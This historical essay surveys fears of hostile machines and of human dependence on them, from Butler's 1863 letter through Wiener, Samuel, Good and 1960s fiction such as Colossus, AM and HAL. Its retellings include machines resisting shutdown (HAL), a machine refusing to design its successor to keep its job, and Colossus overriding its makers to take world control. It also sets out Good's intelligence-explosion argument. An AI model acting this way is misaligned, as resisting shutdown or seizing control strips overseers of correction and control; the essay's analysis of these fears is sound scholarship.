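# Fears of hostile machines and fears of dependence on machines, from the 1960s to 2026

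## Three fears about machines and their forms before 1960

Since the 1960s, people have mainly feared that advanced machines will turn on their makers, or that people will rely on machines so completely that they lose their own abilities or cannot survive when the machines fail. Both fears appear in fiction and film, and scientists, engineers and governments have at times treated both as practical problems. The two are easy to confuse because each involves a loss of human control and many stories contain both. However, they call for different precautions, such as an off switch in case machines revolt and a spare generator in case they break down.

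Both fears are older than the computer, and four works written between 1863 and 1947 contain much of what later writers would say about them. Three terms help in reading those works. The *hostile-machine fear* is the fear that machines with aims of their own will harm or rule people, whether from malice or merely because their aims conflict with ours. *Dependence* is reliance on machines so great that people lose the skill, judgement or power to do without them. *Fragility* is the tendency of a technological system to fail widely when one part fails, whatever anyone intends.

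Dependence, a condition of people, is different from fragility, a property of systems, although people often treat them as a single worry about "relying on technology too much". A town where nobody remembers how to bake depends on its bread factory even if the factory never stops running. A power grid can collapse in an afternoon even in a country where many people know how to light a fire and draw water. The combination is the worst case, because a breakdown does the most harm to people who have forgotten how to cope with one.

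The *switch-off question* sorts most stories: if the machine stopped tomorrow, would people be saved or ruined? They would be saved in stories about hostile machines and ruined in stories about dependence or fragility. The test works less well for dependence than for fragility, because people who depend on a machine lose their abilities while it is still working well, and a stoppage only exposes the loss. The answer can also change during a story.

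### Revolt, and the decade before it

The best-known early story of revolt is *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that gave English the word "robot". It was first published in 1920, and an English version appeared in 1923. The play is set on an island where a company makes artificial workers from synthetic flesh mixed in vats and sells them for $150 each. Harry Domin, the general manager, promises that within ten years they will produce so much that goods will have practically no price and nobody will need to work.

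Ten years later the Robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. They have seized the weapons, railways, ships and radio stations, and have issued leaflets ordering every Robot to kill all mankind, spare the factories and then return to work. They surround the managers' house and kill everyone inside except Alquist, the company's builder. They keep him alive because he works with his hands as they do, and a year later he is the last human left.

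During the siege the switch-off question has an easy answer: if the Robots stopped, the people in the house would live. The managers even believe that they hold a switch. A Robot lasts about twenty years at best, and only one manuscript explains how to make new ones. Domin first means to sail away with it and dictate terms, and then, once the Robots have cut off the harbour, to trade it for safe passage. He finds that his wife, Helena, burned both copies that morning. The Robots win and begin to die out, eight million of them in the first year, with none expected to remain after twenty. The switch works, in other words, but too slowly to save anyone. (An epilogue softens this: two Robots fall in love, and Alquist sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.)

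Helena's reason for burning the manuscript reflects a different fear. Women have stopped bearing children, and she thinks this is because the world no longer needs people for its work. Dr Gall, the company's chief physiologist, tells her that the universities have petitioned for limits on Robot production, but the shareholders refuse and governments want more Robots for their armies. Nobody dares to propose ending production altogether. Gall says people would stone anyone who did, because "it's more convenient to get your work done by the Robots." Čapek's human beings can therefore no longer do without the machines even before the revolt begins. If the Robots had all stopped working at that point, the world would have escaped the massacre but presumably still suffered badly, because it had handed them its farms, factories and armies.

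The characters also disagree about why the revolt happened. Gall confesses that he secretly altered some Robots, at Helena's request, to make them more human, and he thinks this taught them to hate. Busman, the business manager, dismisses the altered Robots as irrelevant because there were only a few hundred, about one in a million. He blames the sheer number of Robots, and ultimately the people who wanted to own them, since demand set the output. Čapek does not settle the matter, although Radius, the Robot who leads the assault, is one of those Gall altered, which gives Gall's explanation some support.

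The play also contains a small example of fragility. The besieged managers defend themselves by running a current through the garden railing, and they watch a table lamp to see whether the power station is still working. When the power fails, the lamp goes out and the Robots come in.

### Lost abilities, then collapse

Eleven years before Čapek's play, the English novelist E. M. Forster wrote a story with almost no revolt in it. *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) describes a future in which people live alone in small underground cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies food, clothing, baths, music and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti, who lectures to audiences she never meets, believes in this arrangement completely, but her son Kuno wants to see the surface of the earth.

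For two of its three parts, the story is only about dependence, because the Machine works almost without fault. When a traveller drops a book on the way to an airship, he doesn't pick it up. He feels the muscles of his arm to see how they have failed him, and the other passengers walk on, Vashti treading on the pages. The society kills babies who promise to grow strong because it believes an athlete could never be happy there. Kuno has to pace up and down a railway platform to relearn what "near" and "far" mean. Later, people give up respirators, which they need to breathe on the surface, and hardly anyone objects. Technical knowledge has shrunk too. Each worker has mastered only a portion of the original builders' instructions, and in all the world "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole."

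The breakdown starts with small defects. Odd sighs spoil the recorded music, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bath water stinks. People complain about each defect, then get used to it. Then one night, beds everywhere fail to appear. The committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, admits that the apparatus itself needs repair. Officials ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the central power station in France. Finally the communication system fails worldwide without warning. The Machine's constant hum stops, the silence alone kills many thousands, and the rest die in the dark tunnels outside their cells.

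"The Machine Stops" is a surprisingly exact description, for 1909, of how a large system fails. The repair equipment is part of the system it repairs, so when it breaks, other faults go unrepaired. Distant cities draw on the same power station. Complaints go to the committee that caused the problems. The door of Vashti's cell still opens at the end because it turns on a simple hinge that isn't connected to the central power station.

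If Forster's Machine stops, people are ruined, except for the exiles who Kuno insists survive on the surface, hiding in mist and ferns until the civilisation below them ends. For them the stoppage is presumably a release. Kuno also talks at times as though the Machine were an enemy. He complains that it no longer does what its makers want, and that it would let people die if it could run without them. Its repair tools, which look like long white worms, drag him back underground. Yet Forster gives the Machine no plan. He attributes each step of the decline to a pressure that came "no one knew whither" and to people's desire for comfort. March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, reads the tale as one of technological alienation, of people cut off from each other and from any other way of living. That reading fits the first two parts better than the third, where a second power station might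 have helped many people.

### Servants that protect too well

Forster's characters gradually become helpless of their own accord, whereas in "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947), by the American science-fiction writer Jack Williamson, the machines that make people helpless are offered on free trial. Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. One afternoon he finds a new shop staffed entirely by slim black machines called humanoids, whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They greet him by name, tell him that they have eliminated unhappiness on many other planets, and politely suggest discussing the liquidation of his business.

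The humanoids mean their motto literally. A Kirkus Reviews notice of *The Humanoids*, a volume containing the story and its sequel, describes the result as a world that forbids anything dangerous, exciting or new. When people object, the humanoids operate on their brains, and according to *Perfect Servants*, an essay on the website Troynovant, the surgery removes even the memory of having rebelled. Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to be the inventor who built the humanoids to end war. Sledge tries to destroy the distant centre that controls them all, but he fails and they operate on him too. Underhill is left with nothing to do but sit with his hands folded.

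The story belongs with the hostile-machine fear as defined above, even though the humanoids bear nobody a grudge, because they rule people in pursuit of an aim that conflicts with what those people want. The switch-off question gives the same result, since Sledge is trying to reach the switch and would have freed everyone if he had succeeded. But the harm to the victims looks much like the harm in Forster. They lose occupation and choice, and after a generation or two they would surely lose their skills as well. Unlike Vashti, who would refuse to leave her cell, Underhill would leave if he could. Williamson wrote in the aftermath of Hiroshima, and Wikipedia's article on *With Folded Hands* quotes his worry that technology developed "with the best intentions" might prove disastrous in the long run. The mathematician Norbert Wiener soon made a related argument about real machines.

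Isaac Asimov, who published in the same magazine in the 1940s, thought that people worried too much about robots. He called this worry the "Frankenstein complex", the dread that an artificial being must turn on its maker, as the creature does in Mary Shelley's novel. He argued that engineers build safeguards into dangerous tools and would do the same with robots. He gave his fictional robots Three Laws, which Troynovant sets beside Williamson's motto. A robot must not hurt a person or stand by while one comes to harm. It must obey people unless an order conflicts with the first law. It must protect itself unless that would break either of the other laws.

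The two sets of rules are nearly the same, as the essay points out, and this is a problem for Asimov's answer. A robot that must prevent all harm, and must put this duty above obedience, has grounds to take away its owner's ladder, whisky or football even if the owner objects. If the machine interprets "harm" broadly and has enough power to act on that interpretation, the result is Williamson's world. Asimov knew that the Laws could go wrong, and many of his plots depend on this. Kanta Dihal, a researcher on stories about AI, calls them "a storytelling device" in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, and adds that if they worked perfectly there would be no story. The Laws do address the Frankenstein complex itself, the fear of a creature that hates its maker, but they offer much less protection against a machine that looks after people too thoroughly.

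### Butler's hard case

The oldest of the four works, *Darwin Among the Machines*, is the hardest to place. It is a letter by Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, and the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed it on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym "Cellarius". Butler applied the reasoning of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machines. He argued that machines had developed, from the lever to the steamship, far faster than animals ever had, and that usefulness to people determined which machines continued, as natural selection does for varieties of animals. People were also adding, he wrote, year by year, the self-regulating power that would be to machines what intellect has been to us. Butler concluded that in the course of ages "we shall find ourselves the inferior race."

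Butler's future machines rule people but feel no ambition, envy or anger. They treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, and he suggests that we may be better off tame than wild. The machines have a reason to be kind because they need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. Butler compares this need to Britain's reliance on its livestock. He says that if every animal in the country died and foreign trade ceased, the loss of human life would be terrible, and that machines without people would fare as badly or worse. The machines gain power over people only because more people each day spend their working lives tending them.

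At the end of the letter Butler demands that people destroy every machine immediately. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he says, that "proves that the mischief is already done." This is very nearly the switch-off question, and Butler gives both answers. Destroying the machines would free people from their new masters, but people cannot do it because they can no longer live without machines.

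The machines in Butler's 1863 letter rule over people, as hostile machines might, but they are probably better read as a case of dependence described in the language of conquest. The fear of hostile machines requires machines with aims of their own, whereas Butler's want nothing and have power only because people rely on them. His idea closely resembles what some AI researchers call gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over people's roles. Butler was at least half joking, and a letter that looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines" is not a forecast, but its argument about why nobody could destroy the machines still holds.

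Butler kept returning to the subject, including in *Erewhon*, his satirical novel of 1872. In a preface, he recalled that the newspaper piece was the first part of the book he wrote. It grew into the chapters called "The Book of the Machines", about a country that has carried out the destruction demanded in 1863. A learned Erewhonian persuades his fellow citizens that machines will one day supplant them, and they wreck every recent invention. But he concedes that people stripped of all their tools would soon die out, and wants to be rid only of the machines they can spare. The demand of 1863 has become a question of how much people can switch off and still live.

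The novel also includes an opponent, who argues that machines are extra limbs that people happen to keep outside their bodies. Butler traced this part to a second newspaper article, which had treated machines "from a different point of view". If the opponent is right, relying on a spade is no more sinister than relying on an arm, and calling it "dependence" assumes there is a problem without showing one. This is a serious objection to fears of dependence, and the definition given earlier only partly answers it. A person who uses a spade can still dig, whereas Forster's Vashti relies on her armchair so much that she can barely walk.

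### An end, or a bad order that lasts

Stories about machines also differ in how they end. An *apocalyptic* story ends in a war, a collapse, or the death of a people. A *dystopian* story describes a bad order that lasts, and it may contain no catastrophe. Machines take control in both Čapek's play and Williamson's story, but the play is apocalyptic and the story is dystopian. Forster's story begins as a dystopia and ends as an apocalypse. Butler's letter describes a lasting order that its human subjects might be quite content with, so even calling it bad requires some argument.

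The distinction matches the three fears only loosely. Fragility becomes visible when something fails, so stories about it usually build up to a disaster. Dependence can continue indefinitely, so a writer who wants a dramatic ending has to add something else, as Forster does when he breaks the Machine. This also makes fears of dependence harder to check against history, because predictions of slow decline seldom include a date, while predictions of collapse may.

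### The fears in a survey of 300 works

Four works are a small sample, chosen here because they differ. For a wider view there is a survey by two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, who examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction that imagine AI. They sorted what they found into four pairs, each joining a hope to the fear that shadows it:

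- *Immortality and inhumanity*: people hope for much longer lives, and fear losing their identity in the process.
- *Ease and obsolescence*: they hope for a life free of work, and fear becoming redundant.
- *Gratification and alienation*: they hope that AI will fulfil their desires, and fear that human beings will become redundant to each other.
- *Dominance and uprising*: they hope for power over others, and fear that the AI will turn against them.

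In each pair, on this account, control makes the difference between the hope and the fear.

The fear of hostile machines fits the last pair, dominance and uprising, well. Čapek illustrates both halves, with governments that buy Robot soldiers to dominate their neighbours and soldiers that then rise up. The fear of dependence is spread across two pairs. Helena's belief that the world no longer needs human beings for its work is obsolescence, and Vashti's distaste for touching or meeting anyone is alienation. Neither category quite covers the loss of ability, however, since a redundant weaver can still weave, while Forster's traveller cannot trust his arm to lift a book. Williamson's humanoids belong to more than one pair, because they bring about obsolescence by means that amount to an uprising, though without hatred and in the name of service.

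Cave and Dihal's four fears do not include fragility. All four assume that the machine keeps working. Cave and Dihal cite "The Machine Stops", but none of their categories describes its last few pages, in which the light goes out without anyone rebelling. Counting a breakdown as a loss of control would stretch that idea too far, because people do not control an earthquake either.

The gap is weaker evidence about public feeling than it might seem. The survey covers imaginings of *intelligent* machines, so it would mostly have left out writers who worried about power cuts. If breakdown did belong in the scheme, it would fit most naturally beside obsolescence, as a second fear attached to the hope of ease. People who hope that machines will do all the work can fear both that they will no longer be needed and that the machines will stop.

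## The 1960s: obedient machines that bring disaster, and computers that take command

Science-fiction writers had largely lost interest in rebellious computers by the start of the 1960s. Marcia Ascher (1962) discussed nearly thirty stories in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* and reported that the domination of people by machines "no longer seems to be a major theme". Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, published the survey in the December issue of the magazine *Computers and Automation*.

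She easily found older examples. Besides *Erewhon*, she cited Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1893), in which a chess-playing machine strangles its maker after losing to him, and a 1926 story about a metal brain that builds 300-foot giants to conquer the world. Her only recent example was "Problem for Emmy", in which a computer that normally solves difficult equations starts typing "Who am I?" over and over. Ascher suggested two reasons for the change. Her survey left out robots, and computers in fiction could seldom move about. Many writers had also adopted Asimov's Laws of Robotics, so even fictional robots had become less likely to rebel. The first reason limits her finding, since a survey of robot stories might have found more rebellious machines.

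Ascher suspected that the public still had the fear even if writers had moved on, though her only evidence was a newspaper editorial that reassured uneasy readers that "one can always pull out the plug." *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage in which the mathematician Alan Turing considered the same remedy. Turing thought that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that they would still feel greatly humbled. Over the next few years, scientists and novelists gave reasons to doubt that anyone would manage to pull out the plug in time.

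In most of the stories Ascher discussed, people start the trouble, and in some humanity destroys itself with its own technology. In "The Predicting Machine" the United Nations asks a computer to describe the world in 2200, and it answers "One world under God", because *Homo sapiens* will be extinct. "The Maker of Computing Machines" is an allegory about an inventor whose computers can pursue goals and change them. He realises that he must give the next series the goal of benevolence. Meanwhile, the present series has invented hideous weapons, and he tells his son there is no need to destroy these computers because they will destroy themselves.

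Other stories concern abilities that people have given up. In *The Silver Eggheads*, writers smash the "wordmills", the computers that produce all fiction, and then find that none of them can start a story without pressing a button. Ascher's best example is Asimov's "The Feeling of Power", set in a future so reliant on computers that nobody remembers how they work. A man rediscovers how to do arithmetic with pencil and paper, which his contemporaries call "graphitics", and people can hardly believe that a human mind can do it. The military immediately sees a use for it, because missiles with human crews would be lighter, more intelligent and more expendable than missiles with computers. The discoverer kills himself when he learns of this. At the end another character works out without a computer that nine times seven is sixty-three, and enjoys the feeling of power it gives him.

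This is dependence as defined earlier, without any breakdown. Asimov was more hopeful than Forster about the lost ability, since one curious man recovers it and others can learn it from him, but less hopeful about what people would do with it. Ascher therefore used the story again under the heading of social responsibility, alongside "The Pacifist", whose hero designs a military computer and secretly adds a circuit that makes it answer every military problem with an insult.

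Ascher's last major theme was what she called literal fulfilment. In "They've Been Working on …" a programmer leaves a minor detail out of the instructions for a computer system that runs a railway, and confusion follows. In "Dumb Waiter" the computers that run an evacuated city interfere with its inhabitants when they try to return three years later. Ascher thought wrong instructions would cause trouble with real computers too, but she expected greater trouble when the people who analysed a problem had misunderstood it, particularly if it involved human psychology. She also doubted that leaving the final decision to a person was much of a safeguard, because the programmer had already decided which questions to ask and which information counted. That person was taking "merely a last obvious step".

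### Wiener's three steps

The fullest argument about literal machines had appeared two years earlier, in Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 6 May 1960). Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960) thought most people believed that nothing can come out of a machine that somebody has not put into it. They concluded that a machine must always remain under its makers' control, and they laughed at Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take over. Wiener argued against them in three steps.

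The first was that a learning machine can outplay its programmer. His example was a program from the computer company IBM that played checkers, or draughts. A simple program of this kind looks at the possible moves and gives each a score, which in the most basic version is a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each *f* measures some feature of the game, such as pieces gained or lost, or how freely the pieces can move. Each *w* is a weight, a number for how much that feature matters. If the weights never change, the program plays rigidly and an opponent can learn to trick it. A learning program stops from time to time, reviews the record of past games, and calculates which weights would have corresponded best to the games won rather than those lost, then plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, the checkers program could beat the man who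 had programmed it. He acknowledged that it handled the end of the game clumsily because it used one strategy throughout, and that learning programs for chess still played only at the level of a fair amateur.

Wiener next granted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but said they might understand it too late, as a driver may see a wall but brake only after the car has hit it. So the editorial writer's plug would be useless to someone who didn't know it was time to pull it. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient's muscles are sound but send back no information about their position, so the patient falls over.

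The third step was that a machine pursues the goal as stated. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy uses magic to make a broom fetch water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener's modern equivalent was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It keeps making bottles, and the unsold stock bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

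Wiener thought it quite likely that somebody would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear missiles. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough wars to train it would probably have wiped out humanity. It would have to train on war games, which need rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but led to the country's destruction. Learning would make this worse, because practice would make the machine better at winning by those rules. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

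Forty or more years later, researchers built a theory around what can be called a *wrongly specified goal*, an instruction that a machine carries out as stated but that differs from what its makers wanted. Wiener already had the main idea, but the evidence for his three steps was uneven. The checkers program had demonstrated the first. The second was plainly true of narrow tasks, but the bottle factory illustrates it poorly, because the owner had six months to notice the bottles and failed through inattention, not because the machine was too fast. For the third, Wiener cited fairy tales and thought experiments but no real accident.

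The article also makes a weaker argument, based on slavery. Wiener wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He thought many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their Roman masters, and that the takeover Butler foresaw would come nearer as machines improved. Here Wiener seems to assume that machines have something like a will, which his three steps do not require.

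### Samuel's reply

The programmer who had lost at checkers was Arthur Samuel of IBM. In October 1964, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) introduced the readers of *Fortune* to the fear of machines through Frankenstein and the sorcerer's apprentice. By then Samuel and his program were well enough known to be part of the story of that fear. He had answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from these by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in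 magic or that the human will is an illusion.

This is a strong answer to the slavery argument, because a machine without a will cannot resent its master. Nobody in 1960 had any reason to think the checkers program wanted anything, and Samuel knew the program far better than Wiener did.

It is a much weaker objection to the three steps. Samuel had supplied the features, the aim of winning and the rule for adjusting the weights, and in that sense everything came from him. But he had not supplied the final weights, and he couldn't have, because if he had known them he would presumably have played better. The theorems of geometry are all "in" the axioms in the same way, yet whoever writes down the axioms may still be surprised by a theorem. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, used almost this example in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he remarked that the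 old saying about computers doing only what people program them to do was beginning to "wear thin". One program had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image, and Good thought some of the computers' proofs were better than the ones their programmers would have found.

Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions supports most of Wiener's argument. In the war-game example, sacrificing the population is a subsidiary intention that the machine derives from the programmer's instruction to win, using the programmer's rules. Samuel showed that human beings would be at fault for such a disaster, but not that they would see it coming or could stop it.

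Samuel and Wiener held similar views on the question of fault. In March 1981 Samuel drafted comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani on an early paper by Wiener, which Samuel dated to 1952. He quoted with approval Wiener's statement that the dangers of the machine came from no independent will and were only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" (Samuel, 1981). But he objected to Wiener's later views, accusing him of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Samuel had written in 1962 that artificial intelligence was "neither a myth nor a threat to man" (abstract of Samuel, 1962, in *Artificial Intelligence*), and in 1981 he still considered Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

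He could fairly point out that twenty years of computing had brought large benefits, but that is weaker evidence against the 1960 article than it seems. Wiener warned about learning machines that people trust to take fast and irrevocable action, and hardly anyone had built one by 1981.

Wiener himself had changed his emphasis by February 1964. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he said that they might, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". If people turned out to be less clever than their machines, he said, it would be "suicide" rather than assassination. He thought machines might one day learn more than people, but only if people had stopped learning. He guessed that people used computers intelligently about a tenth of the time, and said they often bought a machine to make up for intelligence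 they lacked. He repeated his war-game argument, and asked for systems that would show what happens if someone pushes the button and, above all, when not to push it.

This is much closer to the fear of dependence. Wiener had not given up his earlier argument, but he now thought people's willingness to hand over decisions would bring about what he had warned of. He also said the machines could not be switched off for good, because once people know how to build computers, the fact that the machines are there to be used "cannot be turned off."

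### Good's docile machine

Good, who had worked with Turing as a code-breaker during the Second World War, was more hopeful than Wiener about machines that surpass people. Good (1959) had already written, in the research report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (quoted on a website of extracts), that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

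Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the argument that made the idea famous. It is short enough to give in full:

1. An *ultraintelligent machine* is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
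4. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

The third point does not follow from the definition alone. If human engineers can build the first machine, that machine, as a better engineer, can presumably build one that improves on it. But this establishes only one improvement. An explosion requires the improvements to continue without shrinking, and there might be a ceiling. In 1962 Good had wondered whether a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might become impossible to organise. He judged it "odds on" that no ceiling existed, but he did not prove it.

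Good also assumed that going from human-level to far greater intelligence would be cheap. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that building a machine as clever as a man was pointless, because there was an easier way of making human brains. Good replied that one might get ultraintelligence instead for perhaps double the money, but he gave no calculation to support that estimate.

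Good did not claim to know how to control an ultraintelligent machine. He expected a docile one to explain how. But people would already have little reason to fear a machine that gave honest and complete instructions for its own restraint, and a dangerous machine might give false ones. The condition of docility therefore does little to solve the problem. Good wrote little about how to make a machine docile, beyond suggesting that people would train it with reward and punishment, rather like a child. When he considered a selfish machine, he worried that it would hold up progress. He recalled a story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, and he proposed letting such a machine improve itself instead.

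Good gave his reason for taking the risk in his opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", or £10¹⁷. He doubted that anyone would offer more than a thousandth of a Keynes, £100 million, to build it. On those figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify spending that much. But Good also noted that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's value could be negative, in which case the calculation would not support building it.

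Good therefore combined the two main fears in an unusual way. He saw that the machine might escape control and that people might become redundant, but he thought they could not survive without it. In the world he hoped for, switching the machine off would ruin them.

Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century, and in 1962 he had guessed 1978. Neither prediction came true. He was more accurate about the design. He expected a very large artificial neural network with great skill in ordinary language, which is a fair description of today's leading AI systems. He later lost his optimism. The film-maker James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that he found a short autobiography Good wrote in the third person in 1998 to accompany an award. In it, Good suspected that "survival"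 in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that competition between nations would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

### Colossus

In 1962 Good had written that if America and Russia built the first of these machines, the two machines would hold a summit conference and presumably decide to join into a single machine. He called this "a possible route to world government," and meant it as a hope, with some humour. Four years later the British novelist D. F. Jones presented nearly the same events as a disaster.

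In Jones's *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American government gives a computer inside the Rocky Mountains control of its nuclear missiles. The President believes an unemotional machine that nobody can attack or overrule will make war impossible. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks to be connected to it. The two start with elementary arithmetic, and within hours they are exchanging science that no human can follow. The frightened governments cut the link. Each machine then fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to intercept the incoming one until the governments restore the link. In the film, they do so too late to save a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. The computers merge and take control of the world. They kill thousands to punish attempts at sabotage, and Colossus tells its designer,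 Charles Forbin, that he will come to love it.

Reviewers have disagreed about what goes wrong. Kirkus Reviews (1967) referred mildly to "unforeseen side effects". According to SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, the computer "develops ambitions of its own" and ignores all commands, and a media-studies essay titled *Colossus* diagnoses "megalomania". Cynthia C. Scott, however, argues in *Strange Horizons* that a machine with the aim of world peace has to control humanity, because humans make war. The machine's own announcement, as quoted in RetroZap's *Colossus*, supports Scott's reading: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained."

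Colossus ignores its makers' later commands mainly because it obeys their first one literally. A machine that must prevent war by threatening people needs to keep its missiles, watch for saboteurs and make its threats believable. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* connects this behaviour with what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and becoming more capable. Other parts of the film fit this explanation less well, since preventing war doesn't obviously require abolishing famine and disease, and certainly doesn't require being loved. Jones and Sargent also gave their obedient machine a dictator's vanity, which makes it a better villain but a less exact illustration of Wiener's argument.

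Sci-fi Interfaces finds only one thing in the plot hard to believe, that the engineers left themselves no way to unplug Colossus. In the story they have a reason, because an enemy might reach an off switch or a frightened President might use it, and the whole plan depends on nobody being able to interfere. Stopping Colossus would free people from its rule but also return them to the Cold War.

### Hatred in Ellison's machine

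Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) has a similar premise. America, Russia and China each build a huge computer to run a war too complicated for people to manage. One of the machines becomes conscious, absorbs the other two and calls itself AM. It then kills everyone except four men and a woman, whom it keeps alive underground and tortures for 109 years.

In Ellison's story, the cause is malice. AM hates human beings and tells them so at length. Its makers gave it a mind and immense power, but it cannot wander, create anything or belong anywhere, so it takes revenge on the species that made it. Nobody told AM to torture people, and the torture serves no military purpose, so a misunderstood instruction cannot explain it. Samuel said such a machine could not exist, and AM is closer to Frankenstein's creature than to Wiener's war game. The story offers engineers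 little guidance beyond not building such a machine.

The survivors would probably die if AM were switched off, because they live inside the machine, beneath a surface on which nothing can live, and eat what it chooses to send them. By the end they want to die, and the narrator, Ted, helps to kill the others before AM can intervene. AM then changes him into a soft, mouthless thing that cannot harm itself. AM's power lies in keeping people from dying, whereas in most revolt stories people fight to stay alive.

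### HAL's conflicting orders

HAL 9000, the computer of the spaceship *Discovery* in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is the best known of these machines, and its motives are the least clear. Stanley Kubrick directed the film and wrote it with Arthur C. Clarke, who was writing the novel at the same time. I. J. Good advised Kubrick on supercomputers, according to You On AI's *I. J. Good*.

HAL reports that part of the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts Bowman and Poole can find nothing wrong with it, and a twin computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. The two men shut themselves in a small craft where HAL cannot hear them and agree to disconnect HAL if it is wrong about the antenna, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole while he is working outside, cuts off life support to three crew members in hibernation and refuses to let Bowman back in.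 Bowman forces his way through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's higher functions one by one. He then learns from a recorded briefing that the true purpose of the voyage, which only HAL had known among those awake on board, is to investigate signs of alien intelligence.

Kubrick leaves the audience to make the connection, which Clarke explains in the novel. HAL's makers designed it to give accurate information without concealment, but the mission's planners then ordered it to keep the mission's purpose secret from the two men it works with every day. The strain of doing both causes HAL to make errors, which lead the crew to discuss disconnecting it. HAL has never slept and does not know that one can wake up again, so it takes disconnection for death and defends itself.

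Clarke's account attributes HAL's behaviour to conflicting orders. Wilks calls HAL "malign", which seems wrong for the novel and is at best one reading of the film. SF Encyclopedia's "neurotic" is closer. HAL doesn't fit neatly into either side of the exchange between Wiener and Samuel. Its makers gave it both of the conflicting orders, as Samuel would insist, but nobody foresaw the result, as Wiener would reply. Wiener's remedy was to be sure of the purpose given to the machine, and each order might have met that test separately. The fault appears only when the orders are combined, and the people who gave the second may not have known about the first. HAL's wish to go on existing is a further cause, and it is the only part of the story that comes close to an ordinary machine revolt.

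Bowman eventually disconnects HAL, and he lives because of it. By then four people have died, three of them because the crew had left HAL in control of their life support. This is a small case of dependence in a story about a hostile machine. It also suggests how novelists and film-makers got around the limitation that Ascher had noticed in 1962. Computers in fiction still could not walk about, but they could kill once people had connected them to missiles or airlocks.

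These stories do not show that she was wrong about the fiction of her own time, or that rebellious computers had since become the majority. There were other rebellious computers, such as the secret American government computer that tries to control people's minds in Martin Caidin's novel *The God Machine* (1968). But nobody seems to have repeated her survey at the end of the decade, and HAL and AM are the examples people remember, so they may not be typical.

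### The ban in *Dune*

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) is set thousands of years after a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad, which destroyed humanity's computers over about a century. The crusade left behind a religious commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Readers often take the crusade's name as a tribute to Samuel Butler, whose Erewhonians also wrecked their machines.

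Early in Herbert's *Dune*, an old woman of the Bene Gesserit, a powerful sisterhood, tells the young hero that people once turned their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free. "But that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them," she says. Later novels by Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson instead say that the machines rebelled.

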